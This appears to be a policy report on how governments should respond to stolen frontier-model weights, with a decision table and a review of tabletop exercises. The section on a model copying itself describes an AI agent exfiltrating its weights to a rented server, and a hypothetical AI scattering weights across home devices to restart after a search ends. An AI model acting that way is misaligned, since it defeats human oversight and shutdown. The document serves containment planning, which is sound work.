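The notice has to be specific, because a power company can do more with the name of a program and its fix than with a warning that the danger is growing. On 27 May 2026, Australia's Home Affairs department warned 104 government agencies that frontier AI was shortening the time they had to fix vulnerabilities, according to *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a digest from the Australian policy institute ASPI. Twenty-two days later, an OpenAI agent reached the Medicare files. This one case can't show that a specific warning would have stopped the agent.

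The foreign theft can also become a public download, for instance if a second thief steals the file and posts it. CISA should write its public warning by Friday so that it can publish within an hour of the file appearing online.

### The first month

By the second week, software makers have patches ready for some of the flaws the model finds. The owners of each system must decide, with advice from CISA, how quickly to install them. Before installing a patch, they need to know that the flaw is confirmed and that the patch has passed basic tests. They can usually remove a bad patch, but it may disable a hospital's computers first.

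Rushed fixes have already caused trouble. In November 2026, outages hit airlines, banks, Microsoft services and an internal NSA network. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) reports that officials told Congress they had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The NSA outage followed repairs to serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The digest also cites a report, based on three unnamed sources, that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems.

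After a leak, people could easily mistake an outage caused by a faulty update for the first attack with the stolen model. A company with 10,000 machines can reduce both risks by updating 100 of them, waiting a day and then updating the rest. It should update internet-facing machines early. CISA should keep a list of which organizations are installing which updates, so that it can quickly check whether a failure follows an update.

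If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the president also has to decide whether to accuse its government or impose sanctions. Several independent sources should agree on the culprit first, because a false accusation is hard to take back even if the president later lifts the sanctions. That agreement may take more than a month.

### If the model copied itself

Suppose instead that the logs show no intruder. On Tuesday afternoon, staff find that one of the developer's own AI agents, running on the new model, rented the Finnish server and sent the weights there without being told to. This is a different kind of emergency, and the clearest guide to it is the classification of loss-of-control incidents in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

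Gruetzemacher considers only severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A government can write a response plan for cases where control can be regained. It can deal with the others only by changing systems beforehand, for example by fitting power plants with physical switches that people control. He also separates accidental from adversarial incidents. In an accidental one, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to follow. The remedy is an automatic circuit breaker that people can quickly reset, like a stock exchange's halt on trading. In an adversarial one, an AI system deliberately undermines human control, so officials need a planned series of increasingly severe measures.

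He divides the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

- Class 0 measures affect no more than one data centre, for example by isolating a server or monitoring it more closely.
- Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down a cloud company's regional data centres or cutting parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which would do catastrophic harm and makes sense only to prevent something worse.

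Officials may not know whether the agent meant to escape or was clumsily trying to finish a task on a faster computer. They should prepare for an adversary until they find out, because isolating one server takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If the copy is still in Finland, it is in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify. Freezing the server at once, a Class 0 measure, might end the incident. If the copy has already started others at several cloud companies, the response moves to Class 1, but nothing in this case would justify Class 2.

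Several earlier decisions change. The developer suspends every instance of the model, including the partners', and uses a model from a different family to help read the logs. Officials contact other governments within hours, including China's if a copy is running there, because no foreign government stole the weights. The developer also warns anyone the copy may attack. According to ASPI, the Australian government wants to legally require a company whose agent goes rogue to tell both the victim and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

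Containment also lasts longer. Gruetzemacher argues that officials should keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone, since a hidden copy could restart once they relax. He imagines a system that splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a program that reassembles them when the news suggests the search is over. A terabyte of weights would fit on 1,000 devices storing one gigabyte each. No one has reported a model doing this, but investigators should look for stored copies as well as running ones.

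His framework largely excludes detection and verification, which is an important gap because officials can't relax a measure without verification. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers one possible threshold. It sorts incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, which means human extinction. An incident counts as a deviation if it causes less economic damage than American agencies require for a national-level event. That could help officials decide later how serious an incident was. But in the first hour a copied model may have done no damage, so Gruetzemacher's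 window is a better reason to act.

### What senior officials did in three exercises

The sequence above assumes that ministers and agency heads would make each decision on time. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members in a two-stage crisis. The organisers used RAND's "Day After" method, which puts participants in the middle of a crisis and then makes it worse.

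In the first stage, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The participants' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second stage, another developer released an open-weight model with equivalent abilities and few safeguards. The participants could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that had no effect on the second model, which anyone could download.

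The officials stalled early. They had not agreed when frequent cyberattacks became a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing when they should have been responding. They couldn't decide which systems to protect first, because national agencies had never assessed how exposed those systems were to AI-enabled attacks. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a government failure and damaging a company they considered a strategic asset.

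Participants also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted countries or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They wanted international agreements that could take effect quickly, because negotiating during the crisis took too long.

They did agree on several priorities: escalation thresholds set in advance, regular reviews of cyber defences and government specialists who could test a model independently. They also found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence, which supports sending the power companies a notice on Saturday.

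The exercises support fixed triggers at each stage of the leak response. A duty manager who must disconnect the servers after any unexplained transfer about the size of the weights doesn't have to decide whether the transfer is a national crisis. A test within 72 hours would reduce the government's dependence on the developer, though specialists would still need the developer's help to run the model. The trouble over FlowGPT suggests that American officials might hesitate to publicise a leak that could ruin a leading company, which is another reason to set a fixed deadline for CISA's warning.

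The exercises can't show whether the full sequence would work. Nobody stole FlowGPT's weights, so officials never had to freeze a server or choose between watching a thief and warning a target. The open-weight release in the second stage is a fair substitute for a public download, but it gave officials no thief to catch. Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate model theft and involve both developers and the companies that use their models. The Finnish case could serve as a script if the organisers didn't tell participants which version they would get.

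### The third month

By the third month the servers are clean, and the agencies may no longer need to meet every day. Under PPD-41, they could then dissolve the coordination group, but the White House official should first check whether the leaked model still gives attackers an advantage.

Officials shouldn't make the recovery of every copy a condition for closing the emergency, because no one could prove it. A quiet three months is also weak evidence of safety. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the most serious gap in governing AI-enabled cyberattacks is the lack of evidence about actual misuse, since most work has gone into testing models before release. Suppose investigators can link only one in five attacks to the model that helped with it. If attackers had used the stolen model three times, the chance that nobody had made the connection would be

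0.8³ ≈ 51%

A better condition for ending the emergency is that freely available models have caught up with the stolen one at hacking, because the thief then has little advantage over other attackers. On the first-day estimate, this would take six to nine months from the leak, so the emergency couldn't end on that basis in the third month. The official could still end the daily meetings and hand the remaining work to a small permanent team. That team would need the power to reconvene the group if someone posted the weights or investigators linked an attack to the stolen model.

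In the table, "inferred" means that no published plan supplies the step.

| Stage | Decision | Owner | Least information needed | Reversible? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Disconnect servers, then copy memory and disks | Developer's duty security manager | Unexplained transfer of the right size | Yes | Key Practices; order inferred |
| First hour | Request a freeze on the rented server | FBI | Server's address and reasonable belief of theft | Yes, but the thief may notice | FBI's role from PPD-41; timing inferred |
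| First day | Form a coordination group | FBI and CISA | Two independent sources | Yes | PPD-41 |
| First day | Restore or suspend partners' access | Developer | Whether the intruder or the model could misuse the service | Yes | Inferred |
| First 72 hours | Run a quick test of the worst abilities | NIST's AI centre and the developer | A copy of the weights | Yes, if testers destroy the altered copy | Inferred |
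| First week, foreign service | Warn the thief's targets | White House official, if agencies disagree | Signs of what the thief is targeting | No | Inferred |
| First week, public download | Warn the public and ask websites to remove the file | CISA | A matching sample | No | Inferred |
| First month | Install repairs in stages | System owners, with CISA's advice | Confirmed flaw and tested repair | Usually | Inferred |
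| First month or later | Accuse or sanction a government | President | Independent sources agree on the culprit | Sanctions yes; accusation hardly | SolarWinds precedent |
| Third month | Close the emergency or hand it over | White House official | The conditions below | Yes | Inferred; PPD-41 covers only the group |
| To close | Confirm that the intruder is out | Developer and CISA | All keys replaced; 30 days without unexplained access | Yes | Inferred |
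| To close | Confirm that the main targets have protection | CISA | Realistic test finished; repairs or other precautions in place | Yes | Inferred |
| To close | Confirm that the model's advantage has gone, or appoint a permanent team | White House official | Open-weight models match it at hacking, or the team has staff and a named head | Yes | Inferred |
| To close, if the model copied itself | Confirm that no copy is running | FBI and NIST's AI centre | Searches of known servers and likely storage find nothing | Yes | Gruetzemacher's rule on verification; tests inferred |
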